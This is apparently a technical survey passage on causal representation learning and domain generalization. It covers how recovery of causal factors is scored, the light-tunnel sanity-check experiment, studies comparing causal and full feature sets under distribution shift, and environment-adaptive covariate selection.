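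If the class frequencies and the distribution of the representation within each class are the same in every training environment, all three conditions hold and the data give no basis for choosing among them. When the class frequencies later change, only the first condition is certain to still hold. The theory also assumes that environments act through hidden confounders and do not directly alter the relation between inputs and label, which excludes many concept shifts. Behnam and Wang report higher accuracy on coloured digits than methods with a fixed condition, but a representation can give good accuracy without consisting of causal variables.

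It is also unclear whether identifiability itself improves later predictions. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe promising uses of nonlinear independent component analysis, such as learning features from a large collection of brain recordings, then using them on a smaller labelled set. They acknowledge that these results do not conclusively show that identifiability caused the success.

### What large pretrained models change

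The impossibility results assume unlimited data and place no limit on the model, so training a larger model on more images does not get around them. Pretraining can still help by using data that resemble paired views, such as edited copies of an image, photographs with captions, and successive frames of a video. Within each pair, some factors stay the same while others vary. The paired-view theorems suggest that a model trained to match the members of each pair will keep the factors they share.

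Two crops of the same image can share a spurious feature. Crops from one microscope slide, for example, usually have the same staining, which depends on the laboratory, so a model can match them by encoding the medical centre. This may be one reason the features of the pathology model that Filiot and colleagues examined reflected the centre and not the tumour until they fine-tuned it. The fine-tuned representation is better for detecting tumours, whether or not any of its coordinates corresponds to a causal variable.

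## Checking whether a learned representation has recovered the causes

A representation can predict well without having recovered the causal variables. To check recovery directly, researchers can compare the learned coordinates with the true factors. This requires data for which those factors are known, such as simulated images or an experiment whose settings the researchers control.

### Three ways to score recovery

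The most common score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Researchers compute the correlation between every learned coordinate and every true factor, pair each factor with a different coordinate to maximize the total absolute correlation, and average the absolute correlations of the pairs. A perfect score is 1. The order, sign and scale of the coordinates don't affect the score, so it suits theorems that leave exactly those undetermined.

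The R² score is the share of each factor's variance that a regression on all the coordinates together explains, averaged over the factors. A high R² means that the representation contains the information about the factors, even if its coordinates mix them. For example, one network in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* had an R² of 0.92 but an MCC of 0.36.

The third score, DCI disentanglement, also starts from a regression but measures how each coordinate's contribution divides among the d factors. If the shares are p, the coordinate scores 1 − H(p)/log d, where H is the entropy. With two factors, a coordinate that helps predict only one of them scores 1, one with a 90/10 split scores 0.53, and one with an equal split scores 0.

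Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis. They counted 25 that relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI.

### How correlated factors hide mixing

Suppose the true factors are a patient's age and lung density, each with variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. A network learns two mixed coordinates:

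- a = age + ½ · density
- b = density + ½ · age

The covariance of age and a is 1 + ½ρ, and the variance of a is 1.25 + ρ, so their correlation is

(1 + ½ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ)

The correlation of density with b is also 0.89 if age and density are independent and 0.99 if ρ is 0.9, although the mixing is identical in both cases. The table also includes a worse representation, in which both coordinates equal age plus density.

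| Learned coordinates | MCC, ρ = 0 | MCC, ρ = 0.9 | R², ρ = 0 | R², ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and density, separately | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| a and b | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The sum, twice | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

R² is perfect for a and b because a regression can undo the mixing. No regression can recover age and density from their sum, but when the two are highly correlated, the sum predicts each of them well. Both R² scores are then high, even though the representation does not distinguish an old patient from one with dense lungs.

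An experimenter can expose the problem by varying density independently of age. On the new data, the MCC falls to 0.89 for a and b and to 0.71 for the sum.

### Where each score fails

Joshi and colleagues tested the scores on representations they built by formula, usually from five factors and 1,000 cases. They trained no networks to produce these representations, so any wrong score came from the metric. They varied the correlation between factors, the number of coordinates and the number of cases, and made some factors exact functions of others.

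When the factors were correlated, the MCC of a mixed representation reached 0.97. DCI disentanglement had the opposite problem and fell close to zero for mixed representations that had kept all the information.

MCC also ignores missing factors, since it averages only over matched pairs. A representation that kept one of ten independent factors had an MCC of 1.0 and an R² of about 0.1. Readers therefore need to know which factors a score covers. *TRACE* (2026) reports an MCC of 0.970 on simulated images of a cart balancing a pole, but that score covers only the cart's position and the pole's angle, not their two velocities.

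Leaving out a factor is sometimes harmless. Voltage equals current times resistance, so a representation that includes current and resistance already determines the voltage. None of the scores could detect this kind of redundancy.

Extra coordinates can make MCC too low and DCI disentanglement too high. Joshi and colleagues spread each factor over several coordinates, such as the sine and cosine of an angle. MCC fell from about 0.85 with twice as many coordinates as factors to 0.65 with ten times as many, although the factors were still fully recoverable. For a mixed representation, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the ratio of coordinates to factors went from 1.5 to 10.

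With few cases, random numbers can get a high MCC. In one setting with half as many coordinates as cases, pure noise had an MCC of 0.83, while its R² stayed near zero. Joshi and colleagues advise distrusting MCC when the number of coordinates, m, exceeds a tenth of the number of cases, n. But this ratio is a crude guide. When there are many more coordinates than factors, they estimate the chance score as roughly √(2 ln m / n), which is only 0.18 for 4,096 coordinates and 500 cases, even though m is about eight times n. It is safer to follow their other advice and compute the score for random coordinates.

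They consider all three scores reliable when the factors are independent and the representation has one coordinate per factor. For correlated factors they prefer R², although it cannot show that the representation separates the factors. When the representation has more coordinates than there are factors, they recommend using several scores and comparing the results with those for a representation of the right size.

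*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) also warns against MCC and R² when the factors cause one another, and proposes T-MEX, a score based on tests of conditional independence. In the comparison by Joshi and colleagues, T-MEX did not fully meet any of their four requirements either.

### The light-tunnel experiment

Developers usually test a new method on synthetic data that follow its own assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead used a physical system so simple that they thought any general method should succeed on it. Their apparatus is a tunnel with a light source at one end, two rotating polarizers (filters that pass light vibrating in one direction), a camera and several sensors. The five true factors are the brightness of the red, green and blue LEDs and the angles of the two polarizers.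 Since the experimenters set these factors, they know the right answer and can make the factors depend on one another in any way they like.

Pixel brightness is roughly proportional to LED brightness until the camera overexposes. The polarizers scale the light by cos² of the angle between them, plus a small leak, so turning one of them 60° away from the other cuts the light to about a quarter. They affect brightness only through the difference between their angles, but reflections from their frames form a ring in the image that reveals each angle. A small network trained on 5,000 labelled images predicted the LED and polarizer settings for new images with an R² of 0.976 on one dataset and 0.914 on another, so the images do contain the information needed to predict the settings.

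Gamella and colleagues tried one method from each of three families:

- *Contrastive learning*, the method of Buchholz and colleagues (2023), compares environments. It received 10,000 ordinary images and another 10,000 for each setting, with that setting's average shifted.
- *CITRIS* learns from a sequence of images and a record of which setting, if any, the experimenters changed at each step. The sequence had 100,000 steps, of which 80,000 were for training.
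- *Multiview learning* looks for the factors that two kinds of recording have in common, such as an image and a sensor reading.

They then replaced the tunnel with a noise-free simulator, which used physical formulas for the sensors and a small neural network for the images. The table gives averages over five runs. Wrong arrows are errors in the learned causal diagram, and a reversed arrow counts as two errors.

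| Method and score | Perfect score | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, MCC | 1 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Contrastive, wrong arrows | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS, R² for the matching setting | 1 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS, highest R² for another setting | 0 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Multiview learning succeeded only in recovering the three colours. The lamp's current and the first two light sensors depend only on these colours, and comparing them with the images recovered the colours with an R² of roughly 0.7 to 0.9. Comparing the images with an angle sensor gave an R² of only about 0.4 for the angles in typical runs, although this task should have been easier because the sensor's reading is almost exactly proportional to the angle. The sensor's network had learned the angle, but the image network had not, even though the same image network reached 0.993 when Gamella and colleagues trained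 it with labels. Results on simulated data were similar.

### Failed assumptions and failed training

Contrastive learning probably did poorly because the implementation assumes that the same settings always produce the same image, while in the tunnel the light flickers and the camera adds noise. The method worked fairly well on simulated images without this noise, but the simulator also smoothed away some detail in the ring of reflections, so noise was not the only difference. Gamella and colleagues also used the true number of arrows to decide how many the learned diagram should have, which improved the simulated result.

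The other two methods did no better without noise, so false assumptions about noise cannot be the main reason they failed. Gamella and colleagues could not determine whether the networks were unsuitable, the training settled on a poor solution, or there was too little data. They had first run the methods on synthetic data like those in the original papers, asked the developers for help, and searched over many settings. The published results may therefore be correct and still not carry over to a new, simple dataset. Gamella and colleagues call this a reproducibility problem because success depends on details of preparation and training. For example, contrastive learning failed whenever the noise in the causal model did not have a mean of zero.

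They also made one change to CITRIS, omitting a step that uses the true factors to help choose among trained models. They considered it unrealistic to have those factors during training, and they found no sign in the scores from intermediate stages that the omission explained the failure.

The benchmark tests how settings turn into images, but not whether real causes follow the assumed causal model, because a computer program generated the relations among the settings. Gamella and colleagues point out that a pass would also be less informative than a failure, since the method could still fail on harder systems.

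They discussed the work with Francesco Locatello, one of the developers of the multiview method, and his colleagues, then corrected a statement about R² and clarified that different settings do produce different images. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the same recordings to predict how the red light affects a sensor. Its model receives the colour settings as inputs, so its results don't show whether those settings can be recovered from images.

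### From recovered variables to real actions

In the tunnel, intervening on the red light means changing the setting of the red LEDs. It is less clear which real actions count as interventions on a variable that a network has learned from images. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) argue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that a causal model makes no testable prediction about actions until someone specifies which actions count as which interventions.

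In one example, two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, and a score for heart disease equals 2 · LDL − HDL + noise. Suppose a model uses only total cholesterol, LDL + HDL. The covariance of the total with the score is 2 − 1 = 1 and the variance of the total is 2, so the fitted slope is ½. The model therefore predicts that raising the total by 1 raises the score by 0.5. But a diet that raises LDL by 1 raises the score by 2, and a diet that raises HDL by 1 lowers it by 1.

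A defender of the model could say that neither diet was a proper intervention on total cholesterol, because the score did not respond as the model predicts. If we accept this excuse, no experiment can contradict a model that fits the original data. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that four rules for matching actions to interventions, each reasonable alone, together lead to this circularity.

A model with LDL and HDL as separate variables would predict the effects of both diets. But Jørgensen and colleagues argue that recovering the right variables does not guarantee correct predictions about actions. Identifiability theorems rely on assumptions about the training environments, while the effect of a new action depends on everything that action changes.

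Suppose a learner has recovered LDL and the heart disease score exactly, from environments that each changed only one of the two mechanisms. It correctly estimates that raising LDL by 1 raises the score by 2. A new diet raises LDL by 1 but also lowers blood pressure, which lowers the score by 1. Anyone who treats the diet as an intervention on LDL alone will predict a rise of 2, but the score will rise by only 1. The guarantee holds if every possible action changes only one variable, but data from the training environments cannot establish that.

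One solution is to count only the simplest action that produces the intended change, but the answer then depends on what "simplest" means. In another of their examples, a person can go to one of three places on the left, with rewards of +1, −1 and +1. Someone who picks among them at random gets +1 two times in three. Someone who takes the shortest route always reaches the place with −1. A model that distinguishes only "left" from "right" can be correct about the first person but wrong about the second.

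### Judging a claim of recovery

These questions help in judging a claim that a method has recovered the causes:

1. *Does anyone know the true factors, and who made the data?* A test is more convincing if the method's developers did not design the data. The light tunnel is one option, and *CausalVerse* (2025) offers realistic simulated scenes with known causes.
2. *Can a network trained with labels predict the factors from the same inputs?* If it can't, the inputs may not contain the information, and the test is unfair to the method.
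3. *Do the data meet the score's conditions?* The answer depends on whether the factors are correlated, how many coordinates and cases there are, and whether the score covers every factor.
4. *How well does a plain baseline do?* Random coordinates show what chance can achieve. A simple summary of the input is a tougher comparison, such as the average brightness of each colour channel for the tunnel's LEDs.
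5. *Did the test include interventions that the method never saw in training?* When an experimenter changes one factor, only its coordinate and those of its effects should respond.
6. *Did the developers say beforehand which actions count as interventions on each variable?* If they decide after seeing the results, they can explain away any failure.

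## Testing whether causal predictors generalize better on real data

The worst-case argument for causal features allows for changes of any size, but developers need to know how well these features work under the changes that actually occur between hospitals, states and years. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this on 16 tasks with tabular data. On every task, predictors that used all the available features did at least as well as predictors that used only causal features, both in the training domains and in a new one.

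### How the study sorted features and trained models

The tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each has a natural split into domains. For example, the income models were trained on other parts of the United States and tested in New England, while the unemployment models were tested on people without a high school diploma.

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research and, for two intensive-care tasks, a medical practitioner's advice. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects it. The arguably causal features include these, plus features that the label may also affect and features that plausibly, but not certainly, affect the label. A feature is anticausal if the label almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue. The table shows the result for predicting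 diabetes, where the domains are racial groups.

| Set | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Sex, education, marital status, former smoking |
| Arguably causal, including those four | 17 | Obesity, current smoking, diet, exercise, alcohol |
| Anticausal | 6 | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, stroke, health insurance |
| All | 25 | The above and two others |

Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but it is only arguably causal because insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. Insurance counts as an effect because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get covered. The causal sets are often tiny. For predicting death in hospital, Nastl and Hardt classed five of the 7,491 recorded features as causal.

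They trained up to 23 kinds of model on each feature set, including ensembles of decision trees, neural networks designed for tabular data, methods for robustness to shift, and five causal methods such as invariant risk minimization. They tuned each kind over 50 trials and kept the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out cases from the training domains. The main comparison used about 42,000 trained models.

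For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt then reported the models that no other model beat on both in-domain and out-of-domain test accuracy. This selection uses labels from the new domain, so the best reported accuracies are biased slightly upward, but Nastl and Hardt selected models the same way for every feature set.

### Accuracy and shift gaps

Models using all features had the highest accuracy, or tied for it within error bars, in both kinds of domain on all 16 tasks. On all 16, the arguably causal features also did at least as well as the smaller causal set. On seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the most common label for everyone.

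Nastl and Hardt show the accuracies in plots, so the ranges below are approximate. Each range covers all three feature sets and a constant predictor, which makes the same prediction for everyone.

| Task | In-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain accuracy | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 87–88% | 82.5–83.5% | 4–5 |
| Unemployment | 96.5–97.5% | 95–96% | 1–2 |
| Income | 68–84% | 60–80% | 2–8 |
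| Death in hospital | 90–96% | 87–89% | 2–6 |

The choice of features matters a great deal for income but very little for diabetes, where the best model and the constant predictor differ by about one percentage point in the new domain. No feature set predicts diabetes well. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, reached only about 56%, compared with 50% for a constant predictor. The diabetes result therefore provides little evidence about causal features in particular.

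The fall in accuracy, or shift gap, was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features on seven tasks. The gap did not differ detectably between all features and the arguably causal set on 15 tasks. The causal features had a clearly smaller gap on only one task, death in hospital, where the models achieved it by predicting the most common label. A small gap alone is therefore weak evidence that a predictor is good, since a constant predictor has no gap if the class frequencies stay the same.

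### The gain from adding effects of the label

Five tasks had anticausal features. On their own, these features did no better than the constant predictor in the training domains, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. But adding them to the causal features improved out-of-domain accuracy on all five tasks.

This can happen because accuracy changes only when a probability crosses one half. Suppose half of a population has a risk factor, and the risk of a disease is 30% with it and 10% without it. A symptom appears in 60% of people with the disease and 20% of the others. Using only the risk factor, the probability of disease is at most 30%, and using only the symptom, it is at most 43%. A predictor that uses just one of them therefore diagnoses nobody and is 80% accurate. People with both have a 56% probability of disease, and diagnosing them raises the accuracy to 82%.

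Some features that Nastl and Hardt placed in none of the causal groups also helped. Removing marital status lowered out-of-domain accuracy in predicting income, and removing the hospital lowered it for sepsis. Opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control helped predict voting, perhaps because they identify social groups that exist in every region.

### Invariance methods and causal discovery

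Eight tasks had enough training domains for the five causal methods. None of these methods beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features, and most of their results fell between those of ordinary models trained on the causal features and those of models trained on the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found representations similar to their own feature selections, or may have had little predictive power.

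Algorithms that infer causes from data usually returned nothing. Invariant causal prediction ran on six tasks. It rejected every set of features on four, found no causal predictors on one, and returned two features on the unemployment task. One of those features, whether the person had worked in the last week, is more plausibly an effect of unemployment than a cause.

The PC algorithm, which infers a causal diagram from conditional independences, found causes on four of 14 tasks. A version that allows for hidden confounders found causes on one task, diabetes. Both algorithms identified high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, although Nastl and Hardt had classed it as an effect. Wherever an algorithm found causes, the arguably causal features predicted better than those causes.

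### Checks on the sorting

Others might have classified the features differently, so Nastl and Hardt removed the causal features one at a time and added single features to the arguably causal sets. They also tested 500 random subsets of the features on each of 14 tasks. Almost none of these feature sets significantly outperformed the full set in the new domain.

The exception was predicting whether a pupil using an online learning tool answers a question correctly. Removing the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, from the model's inputs improved accuracy at new schools. The skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, but the mix of skills differs greatly between schools, so a model may have seen too few questions on some skills to learn from them.

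These checks make it unlikely that one misplaced feature explains the result, but they cannot account for causes missing from the dataset. The 500 subsets are also a small sample, even for the 23 income features, which have about 8 million possible subsets. The result held in all 16 tasks, but these are not 16 independent confirmations, because four tasks use the same census survey and two use the same intensive-care records.

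### Earlier comparisons of training methods

Other researchers had already found that training methods designed to improve generalization across domains rarely helped. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared many of them on seven image datasets, including one whose domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and none consistently beat ordinary training (empirical risk minimization). Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, reached the same conclusion for chest X-rays from four sites. They also cite a test on tumour slides in which two such methods scored more than 10 points below ordinary training.

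Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt (2023) found a similar pattern in tabular data with the TableShift benchmark, which supplied 14 of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. Wang and colleagues later reported similar results. These studies all compare training methods on a fixed set of inputs. Nastl and Hardt also changed the inputs, so the failure of one algorithm cannot explain their main result.

More recently, researchers have questioned whether the benchmarks could have shown a benefit from causal predictors. One objection is that the features classed as causal may not have had a stable relation to the label. The other is that the remaining features may have stayed useful in the new domain.

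### Concept shift in the causal features

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full feature sets: income, public health insurance and voting. Using Nastl and Hardt's measurements, they found that many features classed as causal or arguably causal had the largest concept shifts. For income, these included place of birth and race. Many of the other features had little or no concept shift, so they gave models a reliable signal.

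They conclude that either the sorting was wrong or important causes were missing from the data. In both cases the theorem's assumptions fail, and the study does not test the theorem. Nastl and Hardt largely agree. They write that their findings do not contradict the theory, and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind. Invariant causal prediction points the same way, since on four tasks it found no set of recorded features with a stable relation to the label. (With more than 100,000 cases, as for income, the test can also reject a set over a difference too small to matter.)

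The measurements give one value per feature, so a large concept shift in a single cause may only mean that another cause has become more or less common. At the clinic, for example, the disease rate among smokers fell when more patients came from hospital B, although the disease's mechanism had not changed. Machlanski and colleagues also chose the three tasks where the causal features did worst, so the pattern may be weaker in the other 13.

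A causal effect can also differ between places. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes may have improved students' results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. If so, class size is a cause of results in both states, but a predictor that relies on it still fails to carry over from one state to the other.

### Shifts that leave other features useful

Machlanski and colleagues also built an artificial case in which the causal predictor wins. The label is

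y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r stands for several features that they call non-causal, and the noise has variance 1. In training s = 1. If b·r has variance 1 and is independent of x, the mean squared errors in the new domain are as follows.

| Predictor | s = 1 | s = ½ | s = 0 | s = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 5 |
| Causal feature only | 2 | 1.25 | 1 | 2 |

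The relation has to lose half its strength before the causal predictor does equally well. Machlanski and colleagues tested only s = 1 and s = −1, the two clearest cases. Their equation also uses r to generate y, so r behaves like a cause with an unstable effect. The example shows that unstable features do harm, whether or not they are causes.

In the earlier example, the tag matched the label in 90% of training cases and the core feature matched it in 80% of cases everywhere. If the tag's figure falls to 85% at a new hospital, the tag is still the better predictor. The core feature becomes better only when the tag's figure drops below 80%. Machlanski and colleagues cite a similar condition, called spurious correlation reversal, from Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024). Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that causal predictors cannot gain an advantage on many benchmarks because the shifts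 leave the spurious relations intact.

The ranking of models can reveal this problem. The model that did best in training also does best at the new hospital when the tag still matches 85% of the time, but the ranking reverses when the relation reverses. Dropping a spurious feature is therefore unlikely to improve a model's score on a benchmark where in-domain accuracy almost perfectly predicts out-of-domain accuracy.

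However, a weak link between the two accuracies does not mean that dropping features would help. In the census comparisons of Liu and colleagues, the link was weak for Puerto Rico, but dropping features would not have supplied the missing feature, English proficiency.

Nastl and Hardt's simulations also suggest that the shift has to be large before causal features predict better than all the features together. They generated data from a diagram with causes, effects, spurious features and confounders, then shifted one part at a time by increasing amounts. Using all the features was best except when the effects shifted, and even then the causal features did better only after a strong shift.

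### Evidence in favour of causal methods

Zhang and colleagues created the missing kind of shift in real clinical data. They used records from intensive-care units in four regions and added a yes/no feature that copies the label with some errors. In the setting with the strongest association, the copy was wrong in 0%, 10% and 20% of cases in the three training regions and in 90% of cases in the test region. A model that used this feature as its prediction would be right 90% of the time on average in training and 10% of the time in the test.

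Some methods beat ordinary training in tests like this, but only marginally, and only when the spurious association was strong. The set-up also favoured them, because the planted feature's reliability varied between the training regions, and invariance methods need that variation to detect the feature. The experiment shows that the methods can help against a deliberately introduced reversal, but it doesn't show how often such reversals occur in hospitals.

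Nastl and Hardt also point to a natural change in hospital records. Nestor and colleagues (2019) trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. The models became much less accurate when the hospital changed its information system in 2008, but their accuracy held up well if the researchers first merged different measurements of the same bodily quantity into one clinical concept. This supports causal modelling only if the merged concepts are closer to the causes. A simpler explanation is that merging gave the old and new records the same format.

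*CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result. Its method estimates a causal diagram from the training data and divides the features into direct causes, indirect causes and others. It then searches for useful combinations of features, such as products and ratios, with a bonus for using the estimated causes. The paper compares this method with the raw features and with GRFG, a similar search that does not use a causal diagram. The table gives F1, a score between 0 and 1 that penalizes both false alarms and missed cases, in the training population and then in the new one.

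| Task and shift | Raw features | GRFG | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| Employment, California to Texas | 0.81 → 0.67 | 0.75 → 0.39 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.37 | 0.79 → 0.72 |

These are large gains on natural shifts in census data, where Nastl and Hardt found none. But CAFE keeps the non-causal features available and only steers the search towards estimated causes, so the result does not show that a predictor should use causes alone. In the last row, CAFE led the raw features by 12 points in 2018, but it was already 10 points ahead in 2014.

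The comparison has other weaknesses. It covers three shifts, gives no error bars for them, and uses XGBoost with default settings, whereas Nastl and Hardt tuned every model. Malarkkan and colleagues write that GRFG fell below the raw features in two of the shifts, but in their reported scores it did so in all three. They also found that causal groups did 5% to 12% better than random groups of the same size, but they report this control for their general benchmarks and not for the census shifts. It is therefore unclear whether the causal information produced the robustness.

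The stress tests of CAFE fit the theory better. On a simulated manufacturing dataset, CAFE outperformed GRFG by 4.3% after one true cause was removed and by 1.2% after three were removed. When the tests altered the label's own mechanism, CAFE kept its advantage under small and moderate changes but lost it under the largest.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test of causal predictors needs a shift that breaks a relation used by the ordinary model, which is trained on all features. To check whether that model uses a suspected feature, the designer can shuffle the feature's values among test cases from the training domain and see whether accuracy falls. The designer can then use labelled cases from the new domain to check whether the feature's relation to the label has weakened enough to make the feature harmful. Without these checks, a win for the ordinary model may only mean that the shift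 broke nothing important.

The dataset must also contain the causes, and the label must depend on them in the same way in both domains. The designer can check the second condition by fitting a model from causes to label in each domain and comparing the two models, using labels withheld from the competing methods. The causes must also help predict the label. On the seven tasks where Nastl and Hardt's causal models predicted the same label for nearly everyone, the causal features had little chance of outperforming the alternatives under any realistic shift.

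Causal feature sets are usually much smaller than full sets, so comparing the two mixes the effect of causality with the effect of having less information. For diabetes, the causal set has 4 features and the full set has 25. Adding non-causal sets of the same size and similar in-domain accuracy as the causal set would separate these effects. If the causal set loses less accuracy than these sets in the new domain, its smaller size cannot be the reason.

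Finally, researchers should not use labels from the target domain to choose models or settings, since a developer would not have those labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that most of the gains on coloured digits disappeared once researchers stopped using the test environment to choose models.

Choosing models by in-domain accuracy creates the opposite problem. In the tag example, it would favour the 90% tag classifier over the 80% core classifier, even if an invariance method had found the core classifier. Nastl and Hardt tuned the strength of invariant risk minimization's penalty this way, over a range from 0.1 to 100,000. Such tuning tends to favour settings that keep whatever helps in training. Their comparison of feature sets does not have this problem, because they tuned the models separately for each set.

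As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues used a separate validation environment, distinct from the training and test environments, in which the planted copy was wrong half the time. With a tag that unreliable, the tag classifier would score 50% and the core classifier 80%, so the developer would choose correctly without seeing any target labels. But this works only if the relation that breaks in the target also breaks in the validation environment. At a third hospital that used the same tags as the training hospitals, the tag classifier would again score higher.

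## Deciding when to keep non-causal features

Using every feature probably worked so well in Nastl and Hardt's tasks partly because the datasets lacked some of the label's causes. Other features can stand in for the missing causes, but whether they are worth keeping depends on what changes in the new population.

### A hidden cause and its proxy

Write C for the observed parents of the label Y and U for the hidden ones. In environment e,

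p_e(y | c) = Σ_u p(y | c, u) · p_e(u | c)

The first factor is the label's mechanism, which stays the same unless something intervenes on the label. The second can differ between environments, and then p_e(y | c) differs too. At the clinic, for example, a different mix of patients changed the disease rate among smokers but not among tagged patients, because the tag was a proxy for the hospital.

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study an example with a hidden parent C₁, an observed parent C₂ and a proxy X:

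- Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise
- X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

C₁, C₂ and both noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. X is neither a cause nor an effect of Y.

The best prediction of Y from C₂ alone is C₂ itself. This leaves out C₁ and the noise in Y, so the mean squared error is 2. Adding X helps because X + C₂ equals C₁ plus noise, and half of that sum is the best estimate of C₁. The best prediction from both features is therefore 1.5C₂ + 0.5X. Its error consists of half of C₁, half of the noise in X and all of the noise in Y, so the mean squared error is ¼ + ¼ + 1 = 1.5.

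Suppose the population changes and the developer keeps using these two predictors. If the mean of C₁ shifts by d, the error becomes 2 + d² without the proxy and 1.5 + d²/4 with it. The proxy limits the increase because it picks up half of the shift. If a cheaper instrument instead adds noise of variance v to X, the error stays at 2 without the proxy and becomes 1.5 + v/4 with it. Including the proxy then gives a larger error once v exceeds 2, when the noise in X has more than three times its original variance.

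| Change in the new population | Error with C₂ only | Error with C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of C₁ moves by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| C₂ varies more | 2 | 1.5 |
| Extra noise of variance 2 in X | 2 | 2 |
| Extra noise of variance 8 in X | 2 | 3.5 |

Zuo and Wang's own simulation trains on pooled environments that already include such shifts, so its coefficients and errors differ from these.

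Searching for invariant features does not help when the mean of C₁ changes between environments. If the mean is μ, the best prediction is C₂ + μ from C₂ alone and (3C₂ + X + μ)/2 from C₂ and X together. Both depend on μ, so with enough data an invariance test rejects every set of features. A developer who then predicts the average label has an error of 3 + d², which for every d is higher than the error from using C₂ alone.

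### Choosing features from unlabelled inputs

A developer can sometimes tell from the inputs whether X is still reliable. In training, the variance of X is 2 higher than the variance of C₂. The difference stays at 2 if the mean of C₁ moves or C₂ varies more, but extra noise in X with variance v raises it to 2 + v. Dropping X whenever the difference exceeds 4 gives the lower of the two errors in every row of the table.

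The method that Zuo and Wang propose, environment-adaptive covariate selection, learns such a rule from past environments:

1. For each candidate set of features, train one predictor on the pooled labelled data.
2. Summarize the inputs of each training environment, for example by their means, standard deviations and correlations.
3. Measure every predictor's error in every training environment.
4. Train a rule that picks a predictor from the summary, with the lowest possible average error.
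5. In a new environment, compute the summary from unlabelled inputs and use the predictor that the rule picks.

The developer doesn't need to know which features are causes. For problems with many features, a second version gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1 instead of choosing among sets of features.

The guarantee for the first version assumes that the m training environments and the new one are independent draws from one distribution of environments, and that no squared error exceeds B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule's expected error then exceeds that of the best rule in the class searched by at most

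4r + 2B·√(log(1/δ) / 2m) + 2a + ε

Here r measures how flexible the rules and predictors are, a is the error from measuring each environment with limited data, and ε is any shortfall in the optimization. With 40 environments and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.39B, so the bound guarantees little for a developer with a few dozen hospitals or states. The best rule may also be poor if the summary leaves out the statistic that matters.

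In the simulation, the method had an average error of 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always keeping X and 3.38 for always dropping it. With only five training environments per type of shift and very noisy labels, it did worse than always keeping X (2.80 against 2.49). When no training environment had a shift, it could not learn when to drop X.

The gains on real data were modest. For bike rentals in Washington, D.C., with each day as an environment, the error was 33.78, compared with 35.08 for least squares on all the features. Invariant causal prediction accepted no set of features and scored 47.44. For census income, with states as environments, the error was 0.6140, compared with 0.6165 for least squares. This 0.4% improvement was far smaller than the variation in average error between groups of states.

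Zuo and Wang also tried a more flexible predictor, whose coefficients all vary with the summary. It did better on bike rentals (30.37) and about the same on income (0.6134), but it can make very large errors in an unusual environment. When they replaced its learned summary of the census data with a fixed one, its error for Alaska was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for feature selection with the same summary.

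### Shifts that leave the same trace

Suppose the average of X rises by 2 in the new population and nothing else about the inputs changes. C₁ may have risen by 2, or the instrument that measures X may now read 2 too high. The joint distribution of C₂ and X is the same in both cases. As Zuo and Wang point out, no rule based on unlabelled inputs can therefore choose correctly in both. Extra noise in C₁ and extra noise in X are just as hard to tell apart.

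Zuo and Wang describe proxy-based adaptation, which includes *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2024), as assuming that the shift acts only through the hidden variable and does not change how the proxy relates to that variable. In the example, a developer who assumes this attributes the whole rise to C₁ and adds 1 to every prediction, while one who attributes the rise to the instrument subtracts 2 from X instead.

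| Predictor | Error if C₁ rose | Error if the instrument reads too high |
|---|---|---|
| C₂ only | 6 | 2 |
| C₂ and X, unadjusted | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C₂ and X, adjusted for a rise in C₁ | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| C₂ and X, adjusted for the instrument | 5.5 | 1.5 |

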